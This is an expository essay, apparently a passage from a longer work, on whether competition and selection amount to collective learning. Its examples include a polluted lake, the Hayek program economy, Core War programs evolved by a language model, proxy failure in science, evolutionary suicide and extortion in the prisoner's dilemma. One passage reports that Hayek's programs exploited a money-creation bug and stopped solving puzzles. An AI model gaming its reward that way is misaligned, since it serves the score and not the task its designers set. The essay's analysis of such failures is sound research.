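| | Total profit per farm over twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| A farm that polluted throughout, in the lake as it was | $10,338 |
| The average farm | $7,236 |
| Every farm, if all had kept their filters on | $8,400 |

Regret compares the average farm with a farm that polluted throughout. By that measure, the farms' only mistake was to give up their filters too slowly. The calculation leaves out the $8,400 because regret takes each round's payoffs as given and compares only how well strategies did with them. This is reasonable for bets on rain, which falls regardless of how people bet. On the lake, the farms' own choices determine the payoffs, so a population can ruin itself by following the best available strategy very closely.

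Other measures of learning also don't track whether the population ends up better off. Harper shows that if a population has a stable mix of strategies that newcomers can't invade, selection steadily reduces the information distance between the present mix and the stable one. The lake's stable state is a thousand polluting farms, so by this measure the farms are learning even as each round makes them poorer.

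### Programs that learn by competing

Some researchers have deliberately built competitions in order to solve problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, created a population of small computer programs with money of their own. They called the system Hayek. It started from random code and worked as follows:

1. Each program looks at the puzzle, works out what it would do, and bids for the right to do it.
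2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves.
3. It then collects any reward for solving the puzzle, as well as the next winner's bid.
4. Rich programs fund mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.
5. Programs whose wealth falls below their starting capital disappear.

One puzzle was to copy a tower of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, with no reward until the copy was complete. When the programs had access to a function that counted correctly placed blocks, the best run solved almost 90% of puzzles with towers 200 blocks high. Without the function, the system could copy towers about 50 blocks high. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could not copy towers of more than eight blocks, even with the function.

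The skill was spread across many programs, in a division of labour that nobody had designed. A few programs removed misplaced blocks, about a thousand specialised in adding correct ones, and others signalled that the tower was finished. A solution could involve hundreds of programs acting in turn.

It depended on strict rules about property and money. One program at a time owned the whole puzzle, every sale was voluntary, and whatever one program paid, another received. If programs make only profitable deals under these rules, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the population's total reward from the puzzle. When bugs or design changes let programs create money, they exploited the loophole and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When a tax on computing time drained too much money, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. Baum and Durdanovic also tried picking each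 auction's winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the puzzle by outbidding everyone else. Those runs never solved a tower of more than six blocks.

The first of these rules doesn't hold for the lake, because nobody owns the water. Someone who owned all thousand farms would save $300 by switching off a filter but lose $1,000 to the waste. Baum and Durdanovic describe a similar failure in earlier learning systems, which split each reward among all the programs active at the time, so a program could profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its actions had made a solution less likely.

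Hayek also faced the same limits on complexity as selection among firms. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful piece of code was too long for mutation to find. On the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial problems across its runs, but never more than nine at a time.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which rival programs share a simulated computer's memory and each is written to crash the others. In each round, the model wrote and revised programs, and selection kept the ones that did best against the champions of earlier rounds. The winner then joined those champions. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to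 stay in the same place.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but a typical specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. It had learned little beyond how to beat its training opponent. When the researchers ran several rounds against a changing set of opponents, the champions became more general and improved against 317 human programs they had not trained against. One champion beat 80% of them outright.

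Across 96 separate runs, the champions' performance against different opponents also grew more alike, although their code did not. The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. They compare it to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently.

Champions sometimes formed loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so a new champion might only be rediscovering an old strategy. The number of loops fell by 77% when each program had to face up to ten earlier champions instead of just the latest one. Real competition rarely provides this kind of memory. The old champions stayed available and unchanged, whereas a firm's former rivals may have adapted or disappeared, and a strategy that only worked against them may now be worthless.

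### Whether relationships can store what a system has learned

Bayes' rule and multiplicative weights describe how emphasis shifts among existing options. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) go further and argue that evolution can also learn as a neural network does. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the connections a little at a time, after which the network can recall patterns or respond sensibly to new inputs. What it has learned is stored in the relationships between units. Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection likewise adjusts relationships, such as how strongly one gene affects another, and that this can give evolved systems abilities that their separate parts lack.

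Suppose a species has lived through many periods that favoured longer or shorter legs, but always legs of matching length. Selection would favour a mutation that makes one gene control the length of all four legs. If conditions later favour an animal taller than any before it, a single mutation can then lengthen all four. The species would have retained a pattern from its past, that legs should match, and applied it to a new case. In simulations that Watson and colleagues review, networks of interacting genes came to mirror the structure of the environments that had selected them.

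The claim is harder to defend for ecosystems. A species can evolve to compete less with its neighbours, or to depend on them more, and such changes alter how the whole community responds to a drought or a new predator. But a forest does not compete against a population of other forests and leave copies of itself. Watson and colleagues accept this, and explain that a trait that makes life easier for a whole species does not spread within it. Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene" fails to spread for the same reason. Without selection between whole ecosystems, the community seems as likely to become more fragile as more resilient.

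They reply that useful organisation might still emerge as a predictable side effect of selection on individuals, and they compare this to asking when selfish traders produce a good result for an economy. The comparison suggests that the answer will vary from case to case, as it does for economies. Hayek's rules aligned each program's profit with solving the puzzle, while nothing on the lake aligns a farm's profit with clean water. An industry or an ecosystem could similarly store structure in its relationships without that structure benefiting the whole.

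### Objections to calling it learning

A learner normally has a goal. The genes in Chastain and colleagues' model share one because they all receive the same payoff, but competitors usually do not. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* compares the two situations under replicator dynamics. The population tends towards a small set of outcomes when incentives are closely aligned. When incentives conflict, as in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, many long-run outcomes are possible and the path is hard to predict.

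Conflict can keep players from ever reaching a stable strategy. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two people playing rock-paper-scissors, each of whom gradually makes more use of whichever moves have done better than average. Their learning follows a pair of linked replicator equations. Each player's safest strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, but the players never approach this. If ties are worth nothing, their strategies move in regular loops. If a tie gives one player a quarter or half the value of a win at the other's expense, some starting points lead to chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until play becomes unpredictable.

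The players adapt constantly, but in the long run their average payoffs are the same as if both had played the moves at random from the start, with larger swings along the way. This is consistent with the guarantees about regret, which limit how far a player falls behind the best fixed move and do not require anyone's play to settle.

Chaos may be common in larger contests. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) generated two-player games at random and found that learning led to stable play in some and to cycles or chaos in others. Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the analysis to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016). They found that in games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Learning does settle in the lake example,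 because polluting pays each farm more whatever the others do, but it may not settle in an industry where each strategy has a counter-strategy.

Another objection is that nobody does the learning. No fish farmer needs to know what share of the lake's farms pollute, let alone treat it as a degree of belief. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because no single neuron knows what the brain has learned either. But it does point to a real difference between the lake and a betting market. The market combines its members' beliefs into a price, which anyone can read, compare with the weather, and use to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The share of polluting farms is a forecast only if someone interprets it as one.

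The most serious difficulty is that the members may be doing all the learning. Sato and Crutchfield (2003), in *Coupled replicator equations for the dynamics of learning in multiagent systems*, derived replicator equations from individual agents who learn by trial and error, with no births, deaths or copying. The same curve can therefore describe a thousand farmers who each discover that filters do not pay, or a thousand stubborn farmers whose farms fail one by one. We can't tell which happened by fitting the equation to data. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) makes a related distinction between models in which the players reason by Bayes' rule and its own, in which the update follows the replicator equation.

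One way to separate selection from learning by individual members is to hold the members fixed and see whether the system still improves. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' simulation, no bettor ever revised a belief, so the whole improvement in the price came from money moving between bettors.

### Criteria for collective learning

"The winners spread" is true of any selection. "The system learned" adds something if four further conditions hold:

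- **A separate task.** There is some measure of success other than spreading. Otherwise, whatever spreads counts as a success by definition.
- **Real improvement.** The system gets better at the task than it was, or than it would have been under an available alternative. Beating the other strategies in the same round is not enough.
- **Transfer.** The improvement carries over to cases that played no part in the selection.
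- **A collective source.** The improvement doesn't come just from members learning separately, and no single member has all of it.

| System | Task | Improvement | Transfer | Collective source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchian's travellers | Driving where there is petrol | Yes, among the cars still moving | No, the sorting starts again if the petrol moves | Yes, since no driver changes course |
| Farms on the lake | Making money from fish | No, profits collapse | None to test | Depends on whether farmers copy or calculate |
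| Kelly betting market | Forecasting | Yes | Yes, while the underlying odds stay the same | Yes, since beliefs are fixed |
| Baum and Durdanovic's Hayek | Stacking blocks | Yes | Yes, to new random towers | Yes, since programs divide the work |
| Digital Red Queen | Beating other programs | Yes | Yes, to human programs it had not trained against | Only partly, since the final skill is in one program |

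The travellers are a borderline case. Traffic ends up in the right place, but the road system keeps nothing that would make the petrol easier to find next time, so "the winners spread" describes the process completely. Digital Red Queen is borderline for a different reason. The last champion was produced through competition with a line of rival programs, but it can then win without them.

Whether the fish farms on the lake are learning depends on the task. Every round they get better at finding the strategy that earns most given the current state of the water, and a newcomer who copied the majority would choose correctly, but they get steadily worse at making money from fish. Anyone who says that a market or an arms race has learned something therefore has to name the task.

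## When the winning strategy is a harmful one

The farms on the lake grew poorer as they kept switching to the more profitable strategy. A winning strategy can do harm in at least four ways. It can benefit its user while harming other people, or hurt its user but hurt rivals more. It can score well on a measure while neglecting what the measure is meant to track. It can spread until the whole population dies out.

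### When others bear the cost

On the lake, switching off a filter saves its owner $300 and does $1,000 of damage, of which the owner bears only $1. A self-interested competitor will adopt a strategy if it saves more than the competitor's own share of the damage, but the group loses if the total damage exceeds the saving. The strategy is therefore harmful when the saving is between the competitor's share and the total, as it is on the lake.

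Changing the figures can remove the problem. A farmer who owned 400 of the farms would lose $400 by switching off one filter, so she would leave it on. If a filter cost $1,200 a month to run, the farms as a group would be better off without them, though a town downstream might still object.

### When success is relative

A strategy spreads if its users do better than their rivals, even if they do worse than they did before. Suppose each unfiltered farm on the lake costs every farm $400 a month instead of $1. The first farmer to switch off her filter saves $300 and loses $400, so her profit falls from $700 to $600. She would earn more by switching it back on. But her neighbours' profits have fallen to $300, and anyone looking for a method to copy will notice that the one farm without a filter earns twice as much as the rest. If one neighbour copies her, the two polluters earn $200 each and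 everyone else loses $100. With a third polluter, all thousand farms lose money.

Biologists use the word "spite" for behaviour that harms both the individual and others. It is unlikely to spread in a very large population, because hurting one rival barely changes the rivals' average success. The biologist John Maynard Smith assumed an infinite population when he defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that rare newcomers can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to finite populations, where individuals can get ahead by harming others.

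For example, suppose a competitor can spend $100 to do $1,000 of damage, shared equally among its rivals. With nine rivals, each loses $111 and the attacker moves ahead of them, but with eleven, each loses $91 and the attacker falls behind. This limit doesn't apply to the altered lake, because the waste costs every farm the full $400 however many farms there are.

Imitation among firms can follow the same pattern but benefit their customers. Two mills sell identical flour that costs $30 a sack to make. The price of a sack is $120 minus $1 for each sack the two mills sell in total.

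| Sacks from mill A | Sacks from mill B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | $60 | $900 | $900 |
| 40 | 30 | $50 | $800 | $600 |
| 40 | 40 | $40 | $400 | $400 |
| 45 | 45 | $30 | $0 | $0 |

When each mill produces 30 sacks, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If mill A raises its output to 40, its profit falls by $100, but mill B's falls by $300. A manager at B who copies whichever mill earns more will then raise output too. As long as the price is above the cost of production, the mill that sells more earns more, so imitation raises output until profits disappear. By then the mills have lost $1,800 between them, and their customers have gained about $2,250.

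The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that imitation leads to this result when all firms in a market have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the proof fails if costs differ even slightly. But when they tested this in experimental markets, the original prediction still described the outcomes well. Imitation may not last, though. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people in a similar experiment started out imitating but learned to do otherwise. A mill that compared its profits with last month's, rather than with its rival's, would have cut its output again.

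*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended Vega-Redondo's result to shared resources and to contests for a fixed prize, where there may be no customers to benefit. For example, two companies might lobby for a $100 grant, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. If both spend $25, each has an expected gain of $25. If one raises its spending to $35, its expected gain falls to about $23, but its rival's falls to about $17. The bigger spender has the higher expected gain until their combined spending reaches $100, the full value of the grant.

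*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when competitors must pay to enter a contest, their total spending can exceed the value of the prize. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small groups of countries. In their model, selection on relative success favours countries that reject some peaceful settlements that purely self-interested countries would accept.

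### When a proxy decides who wins

Competitors often win by scoring well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Universities want good research, for example, but find it easier to count papers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation to see what this does to research methods. None of the scientists in it cheat or change their methods to get ahead. It works as follows:

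1. There are 100 labs. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, and a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is real.
2. In each time step, a lab starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(*e*), so careful labs do fewer studies.
3. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A lab confirms a true hypothesis with probability *W* and a false one with probability *W* ÷ [1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*], so careful labs make fewer false discoveries.
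4. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Each published paper earns the lab credit.
5. After each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one with the most credit founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

The formulas show why careless labs win. The following figures are for labs with a power of 0.8 that study only new hypotheses.

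| Effort | False hypotheses confirmed | Papers per 100 steps | True findings among them | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

In the model, a lab that makes the least possible effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as a careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because effort in the model can fall without reducing statistical power. This harms everyone who relies on the research, because they cannot easily tell the lab's eight true findings from its sixty false ones.

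Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the simulation 50 times, for a million steps a run. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, the labs eventually confirmed every hypothesis they tested. The researchers called this unrealistic, since no lab could get away with it. When they instead fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and the share of false discoveries rose.

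They also tested whether repeating other labs' studies would stop the decline. Journals in this version published every replication, which earned half the credit of a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned from the paper. Effort fell more slowly but still reached very low levels, even when half of all studies were replications.

A simpler simulation without evolution helped to explain why. Half the labs were careful, with an effort of 75, and half were careless, with an effort of 15. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average than careless ones. But some careless labs were never caught, and these had the highest scores. When labs do evolve, the most successful ones start the new labs, so a few lucky careless labs can set the methods of the next generation.

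*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent attempt to rebuild the model from its published description. The attempt revealed a coding error that made the original program ignore changes in how often each lab chose to do replications. In the corrected version, replications grew to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps, because labs could publish them whatever the result. Once standards had fallen far enough, careless new research brought labs greater rewards, and replications declined. By the end, labs were confirming 67% of the false hypotheses they tested, about the same as in the original.

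The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of the statistical power of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this stayed flat over the period despite decades of warnings. These figures are little help in identifying the cause, since researchers might run small studies because they know that papers advance careers. The flat trend also differs from the simulation, in which labs got worse over time.

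The decline isn't inevitable, even in theory. Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if carelessness speeds up a lab's output, but they did not test the full range of settings. They add that many hiring committees consider quality as well as quantity, which may be enough to protect standards in some fields. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let labs spend effort on theory to choose hypotheses more likely to be true. In their model, this could restore careful research even without replication.

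### Proxy failure outside science

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for every rat's tail, hoping to prevent plague. People delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce "proxy failure", in which pursuing a proxy makes it a worse guide to the goal.

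John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. First, a competitor's score on the proxy must have consequences, such as a reward or a better chance of survival. Second, there must be ways to raise the score that don't serve the goal equally well. Nobody has to look for these shortcuts, because random variation will eventually produce them. They also suggest that shortcuts are more likely in complicated systems, but note that this still needs rigorous testing.

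Competition does not always make a proxy fail. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend directly on the quality they measure. The organisation that sets the proxy may also face competition. If a company pays its sales staff by the number of calls they make, they may rush through calls and sell less. The company will then lose money until it changes the scheme or goes bankrupt. This correction works through profit, which is itself an imperfect proxy. If the company's waste harms a town downstream, its profits do not fall, so it is not forced to change.

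Competitors' motives also matter. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulated people who care about the real goal as well as their score. Selection alone would have pushed them to pursue only the score. Their concern for the goal held them back from this, but the pressure remained, so they could still be unable to act on the goal they all shared.

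Even a complete shift towards the proxy can leave people better off than before. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two good things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Their total value is *x* + *y*, and limited resources mean that 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* can't exceed 20. Anyone who measures and maximises only happiness will push beauty to zero and end up with a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if both started at 3, for a total of 6, but a small gain if both started at 2, for a total of 4.

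From this, Neth proves that harm is guaranteed if some neglected good is currently above its minimum and losing it entirely would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improves. The proof assumes that someone eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow. Selection may take a long time to push it that high, or may stop earlier if turnover is slow or copying is poor.

In one of 20 commentaries published alongside John and colleagues' paper, Nonacs questioned their treatment of the peacock's tail as a proxy for his quality as a mate. A peahen's goal may be to have attractive sons, in which case the tail has not failed. John and colleagues replied that a proxy can fail only in relation to a particular goal, and that different parts of a system can have different goals. Anyone who says a proxy has failed must therefore say whose goal they mean.

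Another group of critics, Kapeller and colleagues, pointed out that some proxies are bad from the start, in which case competition did not cause the mismatch. John and colleagues accepted this and now distinguish "open" failure, where the proxy was poor to begin with or fails for outside reasons, from "closed" failure, where pursuing the proxy makes it worse. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help when the failure is open, but will probably do more damage when it is closed.

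### When selection destroys the population

Selection can also favour a trait until the population that carries it dies out, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a form common in models, which the mathematician Kalle Parvinen and others have studied. In this form, the population evolves past a tipping point and then has no stable size to return to.

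If pollution bankrupted some of the farms, they would stop polluting, and the lake might clear enough for the surviving farms to make money again. But suppose the farms depend on young fish caught wild in the lake, and the wild fish can recover only while enough adults remain. As pollution rises, the lake supports fewer adults, and the number needed for recovery goes up. When the two numbers meet, the wild fish die out, even if the last increase in pollution was tiny, and the farms then fail too. Comparing profits wouldn't warn the farmers, because a farm without a filter earns $300 more than one with a filter right up to the collapse.

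Microbes in soil face a similar problem when they release enzymes that break down dead matter into food. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* gives the growth rate of a strain at a single, isolated site. In simplified form, it is:

growth = (1 − *φ*) × *g* − *m*

Here *φ* is the share of its resources that the strain spends on enzymes, *g* is the growth the available food allows, and *m* is the death rate. All the strains share the same food, so the one with the lowest *φ* always grows fastest. But as *φ* falls across the site, the microbes release less food. Eventually growth can't keep up with deaths, and the population goes extinct. This outcome is certain only when the population is very large. In a smaller one, strains that make fewer enzymes can die out by chance before they take over.

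*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves a similar result for a laboratory vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients. If one type of microbe makes a shared enzyme and another uses it without contributing, both eventually die out. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models tumour cells that outcompete others by using sugar in a way that produces lactic acid. Under one set of assumptions, once about 10% of cells use this method, the acid kills cells faster than they can grow.

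Other models produce extinction only under special conditions. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* studies how animals choose where to live. In this model, evolution usually steadies the population. It causes extinction only when there is a strong Allee effect, meaning that a population shrinks once it falls below a certain size, perhaps because mates become hard to find. Evolution can then make the population swing widely enough to fall below that size.

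*Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models but has received little attention from empirical researchers. It lists two exceptions, a paper by Rankin and López-Sepulcre (2005) and a laboratory study by Fiegna and Velicer. The laboratory study used *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that survives starvation by forming spores in groups. Fiegna and Velicer mixed normal bacteria with cheating strains, which produced more than their share of spores in mixed groups but few by themselves. In some of the mixtures, the cheats spread and the population then crashed.

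The experiment shows that the process can happen in living organisms, but not how often it happens in the wild. To identify a wild case, researchers would need to show that selection was spreading the harmful trait and that the population would have survived without it. Habitat loss, disease and hunting can also kill off a population, and an extinct population is hard to study.

### Conditions for harm

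In the models, the conditions in the table's second column together guarantee harm, provided the competitors also vary and pass on their strategies. The last column lists tendencies, which make harm more or less likely without guaranteeing it or ruling it out.

| Route | Sufficient in the models | Harm does not follow if | Tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on others | The saving is larger than the user's own share of the damage but smaller than the total damage | Users bear all the damage they cause | More competitors usually means a smaller share of the damage for each |
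| Success is relative | The strategy costs its user something and each rival more, success depends on comparison with rivals, and no outsider gains enough to make up for the losses | Competitors judge a change by its effect on their own earnings | Spite weakens as rivals multiply, unless it hurts all of them in full |
| A proxy decides who wins | Careless labs publish more, the labs that publish most found the new ones, and new labs inherit their methods | The proxy rises only when the goal is also better served | Failure is more likely when more depends on the score or when shortcuts are cheap |
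| The population destroys itself | The population is very large, nothing can rescue it from outside, and the trait keeps its advantage past the point of no return | The damage fades in time as numbers fall | In small populations, chance can remove the harmful trait |

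## How cooperation can win, and how rules change what wins

Polluting wins on the lake because nearly all the benefit of a filter goes to other farms. Selection favours restraint if enough of the benefit goes to others who also show restraint, or if a penalty makes polluting the more expensive choice.

### Nowak's five rules

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) starts from a simple exchange. A cooperator gives up an amount *c* to give someone else a benefit *b*, while a defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always do better, because they receive the same benefits without giving anything up. Nowak argues that natural selection therefore favors defection unless a specific mechanism supports cooperation, and he describes five.

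| Mechanism | Cooperation can win if | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r* is how closely related the two are |
| Direct reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w* is the chance that the same two meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q* is the chance of knowing the other's reputation |
| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k* is the average number of neighbours |
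| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n* is the largest group size, *m* the number of groups |

Each mechanism makes cooperators more likely than defectors to receive help. To illustrate direct reciprocity, suppose fish farms share small ponds in pairs. Running a filter costs its owner $300 a month and is worth $500 a month to the neighbour, so *b*/*c* is 5/3 and *w* must be above 0.6. Some farms play "tit-for-tat": they run their filter in the first month, then do whatever the neighbour did the month before. Others never run their filters.

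If the chance of another month together is 80%, a partnership lasts five months on average. Two tit-for-tat farms each gain $200 a month, or an average of $1,000 each over the partnership. A defector paired with a tit-for-tat farm gains $500 in the first month and nothing afterwards, so defectors can't spread among tit-for-tat farms. If the chance of another month is only 50%, the average partnership lasts two months, and each tit-for-tat farm gains $400, less than the defector's $500.

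The rule covers only whether cooperation can survive once it is established. A tit-for-tat farm loses $300 each time it meets a defector, so even with an 80% chance of another month, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than 37.5% of farms already use it.

Reciprocity is much harder on the full lake, because a neighbour who punishes Steve by switching off her own filter costs him just $1 a month. If all 999 neighbours retaliated permanently, Steve would gain $299 in the first month and lose $700 in every later one, which would deter him even if the chance of another month were only 30%. But carrying out the threat would ruin everybody, and one broken filter could trigger it. The network rule is even less favourable to cooperation. A filter gives the other farms $999 of benefit for $300, a ratio of 3.3, which is far below the 999 neighbours each farm has.

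### Winning a match and winning a population

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player got 0. Tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts Axelrod's finding that successful programs never defected first, answered defection with defection, cooperated again with opponents who returned to cooperating, and were easy to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won the tournaments because it scored well with many different partners.

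Tit-for-tat does poorly when players make mistakes, however. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* lists the later champions as "generous tit-for-tat", which overlooks some defections, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that did not. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

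All these champions are largely cooperative, so it was a surprise when William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can force an unfair split. Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describes players who fix the relationship between the two scores whatever the opponent does. They do so by choosing how likely they are to cooperate after each possible outcome of the last round. An extortioner might enforce this:

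her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1)

The 1 is what each player earns per round if both always defect. Her opponent scores highest by cooperating every time, in which case she defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points to his 1.91. If he always defects instead, both get 1, so an opponent who adapts to improve his own score will end up cooperating.

A generous player can use the same technique in reverse. She might ensure that whenever the scores fall short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation, her own shortfall is twice her opponent's. Solving the two players' equations together gives the average score per round for each pairing:

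| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner earns | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A generous player earns | 1.4 | 3.0 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 2.2 to 1.4 when they are the only two competitors. But a generous player earns more than an extortioner would against either type of opponent, so generosity spreads in a large population. Extortioners do badly once they are common because they mostly meet one another. When five or more players all play one another, the generous players have the higher average score in every possible mix of the two types.

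Stewart and Plotkin reached a similar conclusion in 2013 for a much wider range of strategies. In their evolving populations, selection disproportionately favoured generous strategies, which under some conditions did better than win-stay, lose-shift. But *The Art of War* credits Adami and Hintze with showing that strategies of Press and Dyson's type, though generally unstable in evolving populations, can be effective if players recognise their opponents and adjust to them. Extortioners who cooperated with one another would avoid the 1.0 in the table.

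Experiments disagree on whether extortion earns more than generosity against human players. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched volunteers with either extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners beat every human they played but earned less than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even when refusing reduced their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more when games were long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortioners then averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People may resent extortion less when it comes from a program, in which case human resistance gives less protection against automated competitors.

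### Selection between groups

Cooperators can lose ground inside every group and still gain ground overall, if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The Price equation can separate the two effects. For groups of equal size and perfect copying:

change in average trait = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

In symbols, Δ*Z* = Cov(*W*_g, *Z*_g) + E[Cov_g(*w*, *z*)]. *W*_g is a group's average relative fitness, *Z*_g is its average trait, and Cov_g is the covariance among the members of one group.

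Suppose two ponds hold ten farms each. In each pond, farms without a filter leave an average of half a successor more than farms with one, but both kinds leave more successors where filters are common.

| | Farms with and without filters | Successors per farm with a filter | Successors per farm without one | Share with filters now | Share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond A | 8 and 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% | 76% |
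| Pond B | 2 and 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| Both | 10 and 10 | – | – | 50% | 57% |

The 20 farms leave 30 successors, an average of 1.5. Pond A's farms average 2.1 and pond B's average 0.9, so their relative fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.6. The covariance between the ponds is (1.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 2 − 0.5, or 0.12. Within each pond the covariance is −0.053. Adding the between-pond and within-pond covariances gives 0.067, so the share of filters rises from 50% to 56.7%.

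The gain is temporary if the ponds stay separate. The share of farms with filters peaks at 64% after three rounds and drops below half by the sixth, because descendants of pond A's farms crowd out those of pond B's while polluters keep gaining inside pond A. Filters can last only if farms keep regrouping so that filter owners end up mostly together. Random regrouping is not enough, because with ten farms per pond, the expected differences between ponds are too small to outweigh the polluters' advantage inside them.

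The biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that selection among individuals or genes could explain most of the traits that others had attributed to the good of the group. Groups usually die out and divide much more slowly than their members do, and migration makes groups more alike. Under Nowak's rule for groups, cooperation needs a much larger benefit when groups are large. The benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost with twenty ponds of up to ten farms, and more than 101 times the cost with ten lakes of up to a thousand farms. War between human groups is one proposed case in which groups fail fast enough for selection among them to matter.

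Other critics accept the arithmetic but regard group selection as kin selection under another name. In the example, 36% of the variation in filter use lies between the ponds, and this figure works like Hamilton's relatedness, *r*. A filter adds 2.5 successors in total to its pond and takes 0.5 from its owner. Filters spread because 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5. In random groups of ten, *r* is only 0.1, so filters don't spread, because 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, which is less than 0.5. The two sides disagree about which description explains more, but under both, cooperators must meet one another much more often than they would by chance.

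### Penalties and detection

A rule can reverse which strategy wins without sorting competitors into groups or improving anyone's motives. If inspectors catch a polluting farm with probability *d* each month and fine it *F* dollars, its expected monthly penalty is *d* × *F*. Polluting loses its $300 lead once that penalty exceeds $300. A $1,000 fine is enough if inspectors catch more than 30% of polluters each month, and a $6,000 fine is enough if they catch more than 5%.

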